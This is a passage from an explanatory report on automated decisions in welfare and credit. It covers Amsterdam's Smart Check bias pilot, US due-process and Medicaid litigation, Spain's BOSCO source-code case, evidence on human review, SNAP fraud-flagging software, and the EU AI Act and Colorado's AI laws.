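The city tried to remove the bias by *reweighting*, which makes some past cases count more than others when the model learns from them. Suppose half of 1,000 past cases involve Western nationals, and investigators found problems in 200 of the Western cases and 300 of the non-Western ones. The usual method gives each of the 200 a weight of 1.25 and each of the 300 a weight of 0.83, so that both groups count as 250. It does the reverse for the cases without problems. In the weighted data, nationality no longer helps to predict a problem, and neither does an input that works only as a proxy for nationality.

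In Amsterdam's tests, this removed most of the difference between Western and non-Western nationals. But when Lighthouse Reports examined groups the city had not tested, it found that the gap between full-time parents and other applicants had grown. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that reweighting might also leave combinations of characteristics unprotected. For example, if there are 100 people in each of four groups, the model might wrongly flag 10 Dutch women, 20 Dutch men, 20 migrant women and 10 migrant men. Women and men then have equal totals, and so do Dutch people and migrants, but migrant women are wrongly flagged twice as often as Dutch women. To find such gaps, a team has to compare the combinations separately, which leaves fewer people in each sample.

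#### The live pilot

In a 2023 pilot, the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the reweighted model. The pilot ran from April to July according to the city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register, but from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. Staff still checked each flagged application, and a different employee made the final decision.

The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were no more accurate. One likely reason is that it was trained on cases caseworkers had already picked out as suspicious, so investigators had found problems in more than half of them. Caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people. The city could have dealt with this by raising the cut-off for flagging someone.

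The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than others, and 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Caseworkers had also wrongly flagged these groups more often. Nobody has established why the pattern reversed, and some of it may have been chance. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 144 of 800 women and 118 of 800 men, a difference of 22 percent. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in thirteen. The city also compared several groups, which made a random gap in at least one comparison more likely. A longer pilot could have settled whether the bias was due to chance, but the people flagged in the meantime would have faced real investigations.

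Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another twelve months. He acknowledged that the city could not "definitely" say the model did not discriminate. Rutger Groot Wassink, who oversaw social affairs in the city government, ended the project in late November 2023. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot in which the algorithm showed enormous bias. The city estimates that it spent about 500,000 euros on the model, plus 35,000 euros for Deloitte.

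Amsterdam went back to relying on its caseworkers, whose decisions its own tests had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, told reporters that going back to caseworkers was also a decision. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare checks, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times.

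## Notices, reasons, human review and access to the code

Comparing thousands of decisions can reveal that a program wrongly refuses women more often than men, but it does not help Anna Berg answer her refusal letter. If the heating agency turns her down because her pension record is missing, she needs to know which record the program looked for and where. American and European law entitle her to some of this information, with different rules for benefits and credit. The agency can tell her only what the software stored when it made the decision.

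### Hearings for people on benefits

In the 1960s New York City could stop a family's welfare payments after seven days' notice and offer a full hearing only afterwards. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court ruled that the hearing must come first, because people with no other income cannot wait for one. The agency must give recipients timely notice with detailed reasons and let them speak, present evidence and question the witnesses against them before an impartial decision-maker. The decision-maker must give reasons for the decision and base it only on the legal rules and the evidence at the hearing.

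The explanation "the computer found her ineligible" does not meet that standard, because nobody can cross-examine the computer. To defend the refusal, an official must produce the data the program used and the rule it applied.

Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court limited the right by letting the government stop disability benefits before a hearing. It told courts in such cases to weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of error under the existing procedure and the likely value of extra safeguards, and the burden on the government. Because courts must consider the risk of error, an agency's own test results carry legal weight. If a random review shows that the software wrongly refuses 11 percent of entitled women, lawyers for those women can use that figure to argue for a better procedure.

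Both cases concerned people who already received benefits. The Supreme Court has never held that first-time applicants have the same constitutional right, but federal rules give SNAP and Medicaid applicants a hearing. Medicaid notices must give the specific reasons for the action and cite the regulations that support it. Recipients normally get at least ten days' warning of a cut, and they can usually keep their coverage until the hearing is decided if they ask for one before the cut takes effect.

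### Checking a data match before cutting benefits

Many refusals start with a match between two databases. The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 applies when an agency compares federal records with another agency's files to check eligibility. The agency may not cut or refuse a benefit because of the match until it has independently verified the information.

Suppose a match shows that a woman on food aid has 9,000 dollars in a bank account. The agency has to confirm how much money there was, whether she could use it herself, and when she had it. She may share the account with her mother and own none of it. The agency must then send her its findings and give her 30 days to contest them, unless the programme's rules set another period. An agency can skip the verification, but not the notice, if its data board finds that the match shows only who received how much from another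 federal benefit programme and that the data are very likely accurate.

Robodebt would have failed this test, and South Africa's bank check probably would have too. But the American rule does not cover a state that compares its own files with wage data bought from a private company.

### Idaho's care budgets

Idaho pays for home care for adults with developmental disabilities, and it set each person's yearly budget with a formula fitted to past spending. In 2011 many budgets fell. The notices gave the new amount without explaining what had changed, and the state at first treated the formula as a trade secret.

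The people affected sued in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, which became a class action for about 4,000 adults. In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld an order that stopped the state from cutting budgets without adequate notice. Once the plaintiffs' experts could examine the formula, they found that its designers had thrown out about two-thirds of the historical records because of data-entry errors and figures that made no sense.

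In March 2016 Judge Lynn Winmill ruled that the formula violated due process because it was so unreliable that it deprived people of their benefits arbitrarily. Appeals did little to correct its errors, because participants got no explanation of their budgets, hearing officers had no written standards for changing them, and many participants had no relative or guardian to help. The judge ordered the state to improve the formula and test it regularly, repair the appeals process, and make sure participants had suitable representatives. Under a settlement approved in 2017, the state agreed to develop a new method in consultation with participants.

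Even a letter explaining every step of the arithmetic would not have been enough in Idaho, because the result relied on bad data.

### Tennessee's Medicaid system

In 2019 Tennessee began using a new system, TEDS, to decide Medicaid eligibility. TEDS cost more than 400 million dollars and was built mainly by Deloitte, which also runs Colorado's system. A group of adults and children who had lost coverage sued in 2020.

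In August 2024 Judge Waverly Crenshaw found that TEDS often failed to load the right data, put people in the wrong households and reached wrong decisions. A household error can end a whole family's coverage, because the income limit depends on household size. If the program leaves a child out of a family of four, it compares the family's income with the lower limit for three.

The judge in the Tennessee case ruled that the state had violated the Medicaid Act, the due process clause and the Americans with Disabilities Act. People entitled to Medicaid, he wrote, should not need "luck, perseverance, and zealous lawyering" to get it. Idaho's formula was unsound in its design, whereas most of the faults in Tennessee's system were in how it handled data. Anyone contesting a Tennessee decision therefore had to find out which facts about them the system had used.

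### What the software has to store

For the heating grant, a usable record of Berg's refusal would look something like this:

```
decided:          12 November 2026, rules version 3.2
age:              70      population register, read 12 November
state pension:    NO RECORD FOUND    pension office, read 12 November
monthly income:   1,660   tax office, figure for October
exemption (s. 3): age >= 67 true, state pension not found  -> not exempt
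income (s. 2):    1,660 <= 1,500 false                     -> refuse
reviewed by:      nobody
```

The income is her pension of 1,620 plus the 40 from her former employer. The third line matters most because many programs would instead store `state_pension = false`, treating a failed search as proof that she has no state pension. With the full record, the agency can write that it found no state pension under her name, that it therefore applied the 1,500 limit, and that she can send in her pension letter to correct the mistake.

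The agency needs the rule version because statutes change. A hearing officer who reran the case next spring under a new limit of 1,700 would approve her and might conclude that nothing had gone wrong. Data changes too. If the pension office restores her record in December, a rerun gives the right answer, and the agency can no longer see the original fault or find other people it affected.

The program should also store the result of every route to approval, even after one has failed. Otherwise the letter can give only the last condition that failed.

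### The actual reason for a credit refusal

A US lender that turns down an application generally has 30 days to send an adverse action notice. The notice must state the specific reasons or the applicant's right to ask for them. Under Regulation B, citing the lender's internal policy or a failure to reach the qualifying score is not enough.

The reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered. If a woman's denial letter gives low income as the reason when the real cause was a short credit history, she may spend a year raising her income and be denied again. False reasons also hide discrimination and leave errors in her credit file uncorrected. Earnest's employees chose reasons from a list that sometimes lacked the real one, so they could mislead applicants without intending to.

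For a points-based model, the official commentary suggests comparing the applicant with people who scored at or just above the cut-off. In this invented example, the cut-off is 460 and the applicant scored 340.

| Factor | Her points | Average near the cut-off | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past payments | 150 | 160 | 10 |
| Share of credit limits in use | 60 | 130 | 70 |
| Length of credit history | 40 | 95 | 55 |
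| Income | 90 | 75 | none |

The lender should give credit use and length of credit history as reasons because they are the two largest shortfalls. It has to give the main reasons even if the applicant would not see how they relate to repaying a loan, but it does not have to explain the connection. According to the commentary, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

If a lender rejects an application under a fixed rule before scoring it, the lender must disclose the factor in that rule. The software therefore has to record the stage at which the application failed. For example, if an applicant was rejected under a rule on past bankruptcy, and the program then calculated a score for her and reported its weakest factors, the reasons would look precise but be false.

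Learned models make it harder to give accurate reasons for a credit decision. A model may weigh hundreds of inputs in combination, and the usual techniques for dividing a score among them are approximations that can produce different rankings of the inputs. Regulation B has no exception for models that their owners cannot explain, so a lender that cannot check its stated reasons against the model takes a legal risk with each notice it sends.

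### Article 22 and the credit scorers

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a law authorises or to which the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards. Other articles entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

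A company could try to avoid these duties by separating the scoring from the decision. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, calculates the probability that a person will repay, and the bank decides whether to lend. An applicant who was refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of its method, but withheld the rest as a trade secret and argued that the bank had made the decision.

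In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit bureau makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which the lender "draws strongly." The court reasoned that otherwise the bureau would owe the applicant no explanation, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how the score worked. National courts have to decide in each case how heavily the lender relied on the score. The ruling would also matter to a benefits agency that bought a risk score and refused nearly everyone above a certain number.

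The second judgment, from February 2025, dealt with the content of the explanation. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to learn, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to her data. Neither the formula nor a detailed account of every step would meet that requirement. The court suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

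For Berg, that would be a single sentence saying that the program would have approved her if she had had a pension on file. A scoring company could tell the phone customer that she would have reached the required score with one fewer missed payment. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in access.

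American credit law requires lenders to give the main reasons for a refusal, while the Austrian judgment calls for something closer to an explanation of what would have changed the decision. Neither explanation shows whether the rule behind the decision was correct. An applicant may get a clear and accurate account of a program that misapplies the statute, and somebody has to compare the program with the law to find the error.

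### BOSCO

Spain gives vulnerable households a discount on their electricity bills, the *bono social*. Since 2017, ministry software called BOSCO has decided who qualifies. The electricity company enters the applicant's details, BOSCO checks government records, and the company must follow the green or red flag that appears, without a civil servant looking at the case.

Three main groups qualify: pensioners on certain minimum pensions, households below an income limit, and large families, whatever their income. The rules were so complicated that staff at Civio, a Madrid non-profit that monitors public bodies, needed more than a month to understand them, as its director Eva Belmonte recalls in Canòdrom's *When the Supreme Court wakes you up from your nap*. In 2018 Civio and the competition regulator published an online tool for checking whether people qualified. People then began to call because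 the electricity company had turned them down, although the tool had indicated that they qualified.

#### The fault

Civio asked the ministry for BOSCO's code, functional specification and test results. Spain's transparency council gave it access to everything except the code. The documents were enough to find two faults, which *Spanish court rejects opening code for automated public decisions* (Civio, 2022) describes.

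The first hit people on a widow's or widower's pension. If they applied as pensioners, the program refused them, even when their income was low enough to qualify them under the income limit. It behaved as if its code read like this:

```
if applied_as == "pensioner":
    if has_minimum_pension:  green
    else:                    red       # income never tested
```

The program refused a widow the discount because she had ticked the wrong box, and didn't tell her that another box would have qualified her. The fault didn't depend on her sex, but it probably led to more refusals for women than men, since women outnumber men among surviving spouses in most countries. A paired test, which compares applications that differ only in sex, would not have detected this.

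The second fault affected large families. Their eligibility does not depend on income, but BOSCO tried to read their tax records anyway. If they had not consented to that, it returned a message that it could not perform the calculation.

Some accounts reverse the first fault. In AlgorithmWatch's *Spain*, a retired widow applies on grounds of income, earns too much, and loses the discount she was entitled to as a pensioner. FSFE, which campaigns for free software, repeats this version in *The social value of the freedom to study source code*. This would be the heating-grant error, where the income test comes before the exemption. Civio's version deserves more trust because Civio worked from the ministry's documents and from the people who had called. In both versions, BOSCO tested one route to the discount and ignored another.

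Nobody has established how many refusals were wrong. By the end of 2018 about 1.5 million households had the discount, down from 2.4 million under the previous scheme, and BOSCO's users had refused more than half a million applications, according to AlgorithmWatch. Many households never applied, perhaps put off by the paperwork, so the program cannot have caused the whole fall.

#### Seven years in court

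Civio wanted the code to check for more errors. The government objected that the code was its intellectual property and that publishing it would help attackers find weaknesses and get into databases on applicants' tax affairs, disabilities and experience of domestic violence. One official warned that intruders might use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

A court rejected Civio's claim in December 2021, and the National Court rejected it again in April 2024. Civio complained that the first judge had assumed, without seeing the code, that the program applied the regulations correctly. The National Court considered the code a side issue because a refused applicant could challenge the decision itself. Meanwhile, the transparency council had changed its mind and dropped its opposition.

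On 11 September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to hand over the code. Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025* (2025) accepts that copyright covers the program and that disclosure carries some risk. But Spanish law allows these interests to block access only after a court has weighed them against the public interest, and the lower courts had not done so. A risk common to all programs could not justify keeping this one secret, because the same argument would block access to all public code.

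The judges counted the purpose of the discount and the way BOSCO works in favor of disclosure. The program refuses applications without giving reasons, and applicants have no other way to learn them, which makes it hard to write a complaint. An automated error is also repeated in every similar case. The ministry's description of how the program works was not enough, because only the code could show whether the instructions followed the regulations. The court pointed out that the government had published the code of its Covid contact-tracing app. The judges also suggested conditions that could limit the damage from disclosure, such as a ban on passing the code on.

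The ruling's reasoning fits the applicants' situation better than the National Court's. A widow can contest a decision in theory, but she has nothing to argue if she does not know that she ticked the wrong box. Civio (2025) reads the judgment as applying to any public program that affects citizens' rights. Under the judgment's slightly narrower wording, transparency may "on occasion" require access to the source code. France treats source code as a public document, according to AlgorithmWatch, but its highest administrative court refused in 2019 to order the release of an algorithm that a university used to select students.

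#### After the ruling

Civio won the case but reports that it had still not received the code at the end of 2025, and it made enforcing the ruling one of its goals for 2026. *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the group was preparing to use the judgment against other administrations that refuse access, including the social security and employment services. There appears to be no public report that the ministry has handed over the code since.

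The specification and the test cases, which the ministry handed over within a year or so, revealed the two known errors. If an agency published those documents from the start, along with the reasons for each refusal, it would expose many faults without a dispute about security. Finding errors that programmers made after the specification was written, like most of those Citron found in Colorado, still requires the code. Publishing the documents or the code would not have helped Berg, whose problem was a missing record.

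### Does a human reviewer help?

BOSCO has no human reviewer, and Spain's data protection agency held in November 2024 that it makes automated decisions under Article 22. One argument for having an official confirm every refusal is that a caseworker can accept a paper pension letter, notice that a widow has ticked the wrong box, and judge whether someone "unreasonably" turned down a job. A caseworker can also be held responsible. *FairCare Verification* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists policy memo about Medicaid, points out that the usual means of accountability rely on a person who can explain a decision and answer for it.

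The evidence that human reviewers correct the software's decisions is mixed. In 2014, Poland introduced a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Employment office staff could change the result, but they did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases, according to figures obtained by the Polish digital rights group Panoptykon. Staff had little time to question the results, and it is hard to believe that a program based on a short questionnaire was right often enough to explain so low a rate.

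Michigan's MiDAS allows a rougher comparison. A review found that 93 percent of the roughly 22,000 accusations the software made alone were wrong. Of another 31,000 or so in which an employee played some part, about 44 percent were wrong. Human involvement seems to have reduced errors, although the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, and the error rate was still high.

In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) report three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. In the second experiment, people followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the group concerned. This did not recur in the third, which tested 1,345 civil servants shortly after a national scandal over discrimination in childcare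 benefits that may have made them unusually alert.

The best evidence for human review comes from Allegheny County's child welfare hotline, where a technical fault made the county's tool display wrong risk scores for a time. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that call screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even though overriding a recommendation could require a supervisor's approval. The screeners could compare the score with other information about each family, which a caseworker who sees only a red flag cannot do.

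European data protection authorities apply a similar standard. Under their guidance on Article 22, human involvement counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. An agency can check whether its reviewers meet this standard by slipping in test cases with a known error, such as an applicant whose pension record is missing, and counting how many they catch. If they approve 48 of 50 wrongful refusals, the review is a formality. The agency can also have a second group decide the same cases without seeing the program's answer, to measure how much that answer influences the first group.

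Human reviewers also have biases, as caseworkers did in the Dutch student-grant checks and in Amsterdam. An agency that adds human review has to test the reviewers' decisions too.

### Flagged cases in US food aid

These questions have become urgent in SNAP, which helps about 36 million Americans. The federal government used to pay for all the benefits, but under the 2025 budget law, most states with a payment error rate of 6 percent or higher will have to pay 5, 10 or 15 percent of the cost. The national error rate in 2025 was 10.62 percent. U.S. Digital Response's *SNAP Payment Accuracy Playbook* says the change takes effect in fiscal year 2028 and warns that two-thirds of states could owe at least $100 million more a year.

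A state owes 15 percent of the benefits it issues if its error rate is 10 percent or higher, and 10 percent if the rate is just below that. A state that issues $2 billion a year would owe $300 million with an error rate of 10.5 percent and $200 million with a rate of 9.5 percent.

*SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* (Blake, 2026) describes four states that have turned to software that flags doubtful cases. Michigan's MiCARA combines AI with fixed rules and checks cases before approval. Nevada spent about $1 million on a system from the software company SAS that gives each possible error a risk score, so that staff can start with the most likely ones. West Virginia has bought the same product for nearly $900,000 and expects it to be fully working by early 2027. Florida's legislature has set aside $4 million for a system of its own.

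Michigan reports 17,500 reviews in three months and $150,000 in potential errors, or less than $9 a review. SAS credits its system with helping Nevada find $130,000 a month in overpayments. Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia say that caseworkers make the decisions. Michigan has not disclosed how often MiCARA flags a correct case, so there is no way to tell how much staff time false alarms take or how much they burden applicants.

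#### What the error rate leaves out

The official error rate counts only overpayments and underpayments to people who receive aid. A separate measure covers families the state wrongly refused, so a state can improve its error rate by turning away people who qualify.

Suppose a state pays 1,000 households 200 dollars each, and 100 of them are not entitled to anything. It has misspent 20,000 of 200,000 dollars, an error rate of 10 percent. The software flags 100 households, half of them correctly, and hurried caseworkers close all 100 cases. The state now pays 180,000 dollars, of which 10,000 goes to the wrong people, so its error rate falls to 5.6 percent, below the threshold. The rate does not count the 50 households that lost food aid they were entitled to.

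A software flag can determine which families have to provide more evidence, even when a caseworker legally makes the decision. The caseworker may ask flagged families for more documents than other applicants and close a file when one is late, without ever refusing an application. If the software flags irregular earnings, people with changing shifts will face these requests more often.

#### The case for flags

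One argument for flags is that most payment errors are honest mistakes, which flags can catch early. Code for America's *Reducing Payment Error Rates for SNAP* attributes payment errors to administrative errors and client confusion, among other causes, and SAS writes that they often arise when people fill in forms or staff enter data. If a caseworker types $2,100 of rent as $210, the family's food benefits will be too low. A flag before approval can let staff correct the figure the same day.

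Overpayments hurt families too, because a SNAP household normally has to repay them even if the agency made the mistake. Catching an overpayment in the first month may spare a family a debt that would otherwise grow for a year. Nevada has said that its system has caused no wrongful denials or delays.

That argument is sound to the extent that the software checks for underpayments as thoroughly as for overpayments. The published results are mostly about money the states could save. Nevada's assurance is also hard to assess unless someone decides a random sample of flagged cases afresh. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) quotes advocates who see little evidence of safeguards.

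A state could check how software flags affect households by recording the reason for each flag, what the caseworker asked for and how the case ended. It could then compare flagged households with a random group of unflagged ones, counting both the underpayments corrected and the families who lost aid and won it back on appeal. The state should also tell flagged families what triggered the flag. If it was a wrongly recorded rent of 210 dollars, for example, the family could correct it with one receipt.

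## Which regulators oversee eligibility software and what AI laws add

A state that uses software to flag doubtful food-aid cases has to follow the SNAP rules whatever kind of software it buys. Newer laws add duties to test such systems or explain their results, but some cover only artificial intelligence, so an agency or lender has to find out whether its software counts as AI.

### What counts as AI in Europe

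The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers systems that infer from their input how to produce an output, such as a score or a decision. Its preamble excludes systems that run on "rules defined solely by natural persons". The Act does not cover the heating-grant program under this test, because people wrote both of its conditions and the program only applies them.

Large benefits systems are harder to classify. The preamble also counts "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" as AI, and the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) give as an example early medical diagnosis programs, which used knowledge supplied by doctors to draw conclusions from a patient's symptoms. A benefits engine that chains thousands of rules together works in much the same way. According to Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025),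 a law-firm commentary on the draft, the Commission magnified the contradictions in the preamble. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

It is also unclear whether a program counts as an AI system if a language model drafted its rules. The finished program is fixed, but its rules were not defined by people alone. The Commission looks at how developers build a system as well as how it runs, so the heating-grant program might be an AI system if a model wrote it and ordinary software if an employee wrote the same code. A court could avoid that odd result by treating rules that staff have reviewed and approved as the staff's own.

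The European Commission's guidelines on what counts as AI include fraud detectors trained on labelled transactions, but they exclude some uses of logistic regression, a long-established statistical method that many credit models use. A bank's scoring model may therefore fall outside the definition even if it learns from past loans. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on the definition of AI systems* says the guidelines exclude such methods because they do not go beyond "basic data processing". The Irish Council for Civil Liberties objects, in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, that the Commission also excludes systems because a basic statistical rule could match their performance.

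A lender would be unwise to rely on this exclusion, because the passage on regression concerns systems that speed up or approximate mathematical optimisation, not systems that predict whether a person will repay. The Act also lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, and that entry would have little effect if the law did not cover scores built in the usual way.

Other laws have different triggers. Article 22 of the GDPR depends on automation, not AI, so it covers BOSCO even though people wrote all its rules. Discrimination law depends on how a decision treats people, so it covers decisions made by caseworkers as well as by learned models. In 2024 the Justice Department and eight other US agencies likewise said their existing powers apply to "software and algorithmic processes, including AI". The table compares the three European triggers.

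| Law | Heating-grant program | DUO's points table | Bank's model learned from past loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Outside | Probably outside, since staff set the points | Probably covered |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Covered if nobody reviews the refusal | Doubtful, since caseworkers chose whom to visit | Covered if the lender draws strongly on the score |
| Discrimination law | Covered | Covered | Covered |

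### What the AI Act requires

The Act puts its heaviest duties on a list of high-risk uses in Annex III. One entry covers AI that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits and services, as McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* explains. Another covers AI that assesses people's creditworthiness, except when it is used to detect financial fraud. Neither entry names student grants, and the entries on education deal with admission, assessment and exam monitoring. A student finance agency might therefore have to argue over whether its grants are "essential" assistance.

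Some systems in these fields are exempt from the high-risk class because they perform only a narrow procedural task. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) gives the example of software that checks students' identity documents during an exam while a human decides whether they may continue. By the same reasoning, software that only read the amount on Anna Berg's pension letter would probably be exempt. A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. According to the law firm Freshfields, human involvement does not exempt a system either. Amsterdam's Smart Check, which scored welfare applicants based on past investigations, would therefore probably have been high-risk even though staff made the final decisions.

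The Act divides the duties between two parties. The *provider* develops the system, or has someone develop it under the provider's name. It must examine the training data for bias, document the system, build in logging and human oversight, and register the system in an EU database. Before launch, it must also assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements. For benefits and credit systems, the provider makes this assessment without an outside inspector.

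The *deployer*, which uses the system, must assign competent staff to oversee it, keep the logs for at least six months and tell people that a high-risk system helps to decide their case. Public bodies and lenders must also assess in advance how the system could harm people's fundamental rights, including which groups are at risk. Someone harmed by a decision can demand an explanation of the system's role in it. An agency that builds and runs its own model has both sets of duties.

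National market surveillance authorities will enforce these rules, and for banks the financial supervisor will usually do so. Equality bodies, which handle discrimination complaints, can obtain the documentation through these authorities. Each member state decides whether its own public bodies can face fines.

### The postponement

Lenders and benefits agencies originally had to comply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation, moved the date to 2 December 2027 because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendment appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the old deadline, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026).

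Systems already in use on the new date get more time. A bank that launches a scoring model in November 2027, for example, can keep using it without meeting the high-risk rules until it makes a significant change to the design. Lawyers will probably dispute whether retraining the model on newer loans counts. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they make no such change.

The amendments also widened the permission to use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, for bias testing. The Act originally gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems, under strict safeguards. It now also covers deployers and other AI systems, and the preamble mentions biased eligibility tools for public permits and licences as a reason. The wider permission applies before December 2027.

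However, the permission covers only AI. An agency with a points table like DUO's would still need another legal basis for using data on students' origin, or would have to ask the statistics office for totals, as DUO's auditors did. The restriction does not affect tests by sex or age, because European law does not class either as sensitive data.

### United States: the federal memorandum

In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21 on federal agencies' use of AI. It defines AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to introduce safeguards for such systems, including testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring and a way for people to appeal. An agency that could not comply had to stop using the system unless it obtained a waiver.

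The memorandum binds federal agencies. States decide who gets SNAP and Medicaid, so the memorandum doesn't cover software like Tennessee's Medicaid system unless a federal agency runs it or has someone run it on the agency's behalf.

### Colorado's two laws

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in 2024. It would have required developers and users of high-risk AI to carry out impact assessments and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The legislature delayed its start from February to June 2026, and the law drew industry criticism and a federal lawsuit, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, and the original law never took effect.

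The replacement covers more software but requires less. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to any technology that uses computation on personal data to help make a decision about someone, with exceptions for tools such as calculators and for spreadsheets that people analyse by hand. A hand-written rules engine counts if its output materially influences a decision on lending, public benefits or another listed field. But the new act drops the duty to prevent discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026) and the impact assessments (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026).

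The act instead gives people rights after a refusal. Suppose Anna Berg lived in Colorado and a company covered by the act had refused her. Within 30 days, the company would have to describe the decision and the software's role in plain language. On request, it would have to name the sources of the data it used, tell her how to correct errors and offer a review by someone with authority to change the result. That would probably expose the missing pension record. The right to a review applies only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and the act does not require anyone to correct a score.

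The act lists public benefits, but it may not apply to the agencies that pay them. It places these duties on a "person doing business in Colorado" without specifying whether that includes a state agency. It also exempts organisations covered by the federal health privacy law, and their contractors, from most of its duties. That privacy law covers state Medicaid programmes, so most of the act probably does not apply to Medicaid decisions made by Colorado's benefits system, in which Citron found hundreds of incorrect rules.

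A developer can still share liability under the state's existing discrimination laws, and the act voids contract clauses that would make a customer pay for the developer's own discrimination.

Only the attorney general can enforce the new rights. Until 2030, he must normally give a company 60 days to fix a violation before he sues, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first financial year, assuming the work needs 0.4 of a full-time post.

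The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it. California's rules on automated decisions take effect the same day. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026), they cover lending but not public benefits, and only businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million. They apply only when software makes the decision without real human involvement, so a lender can avoid them by having a trained employee review each application, with authority to change the result. Otherwise, it must let applicants opt out of the software or appeal to a human.

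### Who has acted

Nobody has yet used these new rules against a benefits agency or a lender, because their duties have not taken effect. Those who have acted relied on older law or had no enforcement powers. The table gives one example of each.

| Who acted | System | Result |
|---|---|---|
| State attorney general | Earnest's student-loan models, with a disputed variable in use until 2017 | $2.5 million settlement in 2025 |
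| Data protection authority | BOSCO, in use since 2017 | Finding in 2024 that it makes automated decisions |
| Court | Tennessee's Medicaid system, in use since 2019 | Ruling in 2024 that the state broke the law |
| Auditors, after press reports | DUO's risk score, in use from 2012 | Apology in 2024, then refunds and compensation |
| Advocacy groups | Deloitte's Medicaid systems in several states | Complaint to a federal regulator in 2024, with no announced result by that October |

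The groups in the last row are Upturn, the National Health Law Program and the Electronic Privacy Information Center. In January 2024 they asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to act against Deloitte. Most challenges to benefits software target the state that uses it, but this one targets the contractor.

The FTC can stop a business practice as unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. Upturn's *Supplemental Evidence to our Federal Trade Commission Deloitte Complaint*, a letter of October 2024, argues that all three conditions are met because people lose health coverage through errors, they cannot choose another eligibility system, and wrongful refusals benefit no consumer. The groups allege that when Deloitte learns of a fault, it does not fix it promptly or look for it in other states where it runs similar software. They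 do not object to the mistakes as such.

The letter lists faults that appeared in more than one state. Systems in Texas and Florida miscalculated coverage after childbirth. In Texas and Colorado, people lost coverage for not sending documents they had already uploaded. Systems in Tennessee and Michigan made errors in assessing disabled people whose eligibility depended on an earlier federal benefit. A Deloitte employee testified in a Florida trial that the company helps more than 20 states produce Medicaid notices and that its teams do not routinely share information about problems. The groups add that states often pay Deloitte extra for corrections.

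These are the complainants' allegations, but the testimony came from Deloitte's side, and the similar faults are hard to dismiss as coincidence. The complaint does not depend on whether the software is AI or whether it discriminates, so the FTC's decision to stop bringing disparate impact claims gives the agency no reason to drop it.

### Should the law require testing?

Business groups argue that the existing law is enough. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, that Colorado's draft rules go beyond the statute and that the state never estimated what they would cost companies. The attorney general has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but the Chamber replies that this promise is not binding.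 It wants at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties taking effect. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology and banking groups also warned of conflicts with existing laws.

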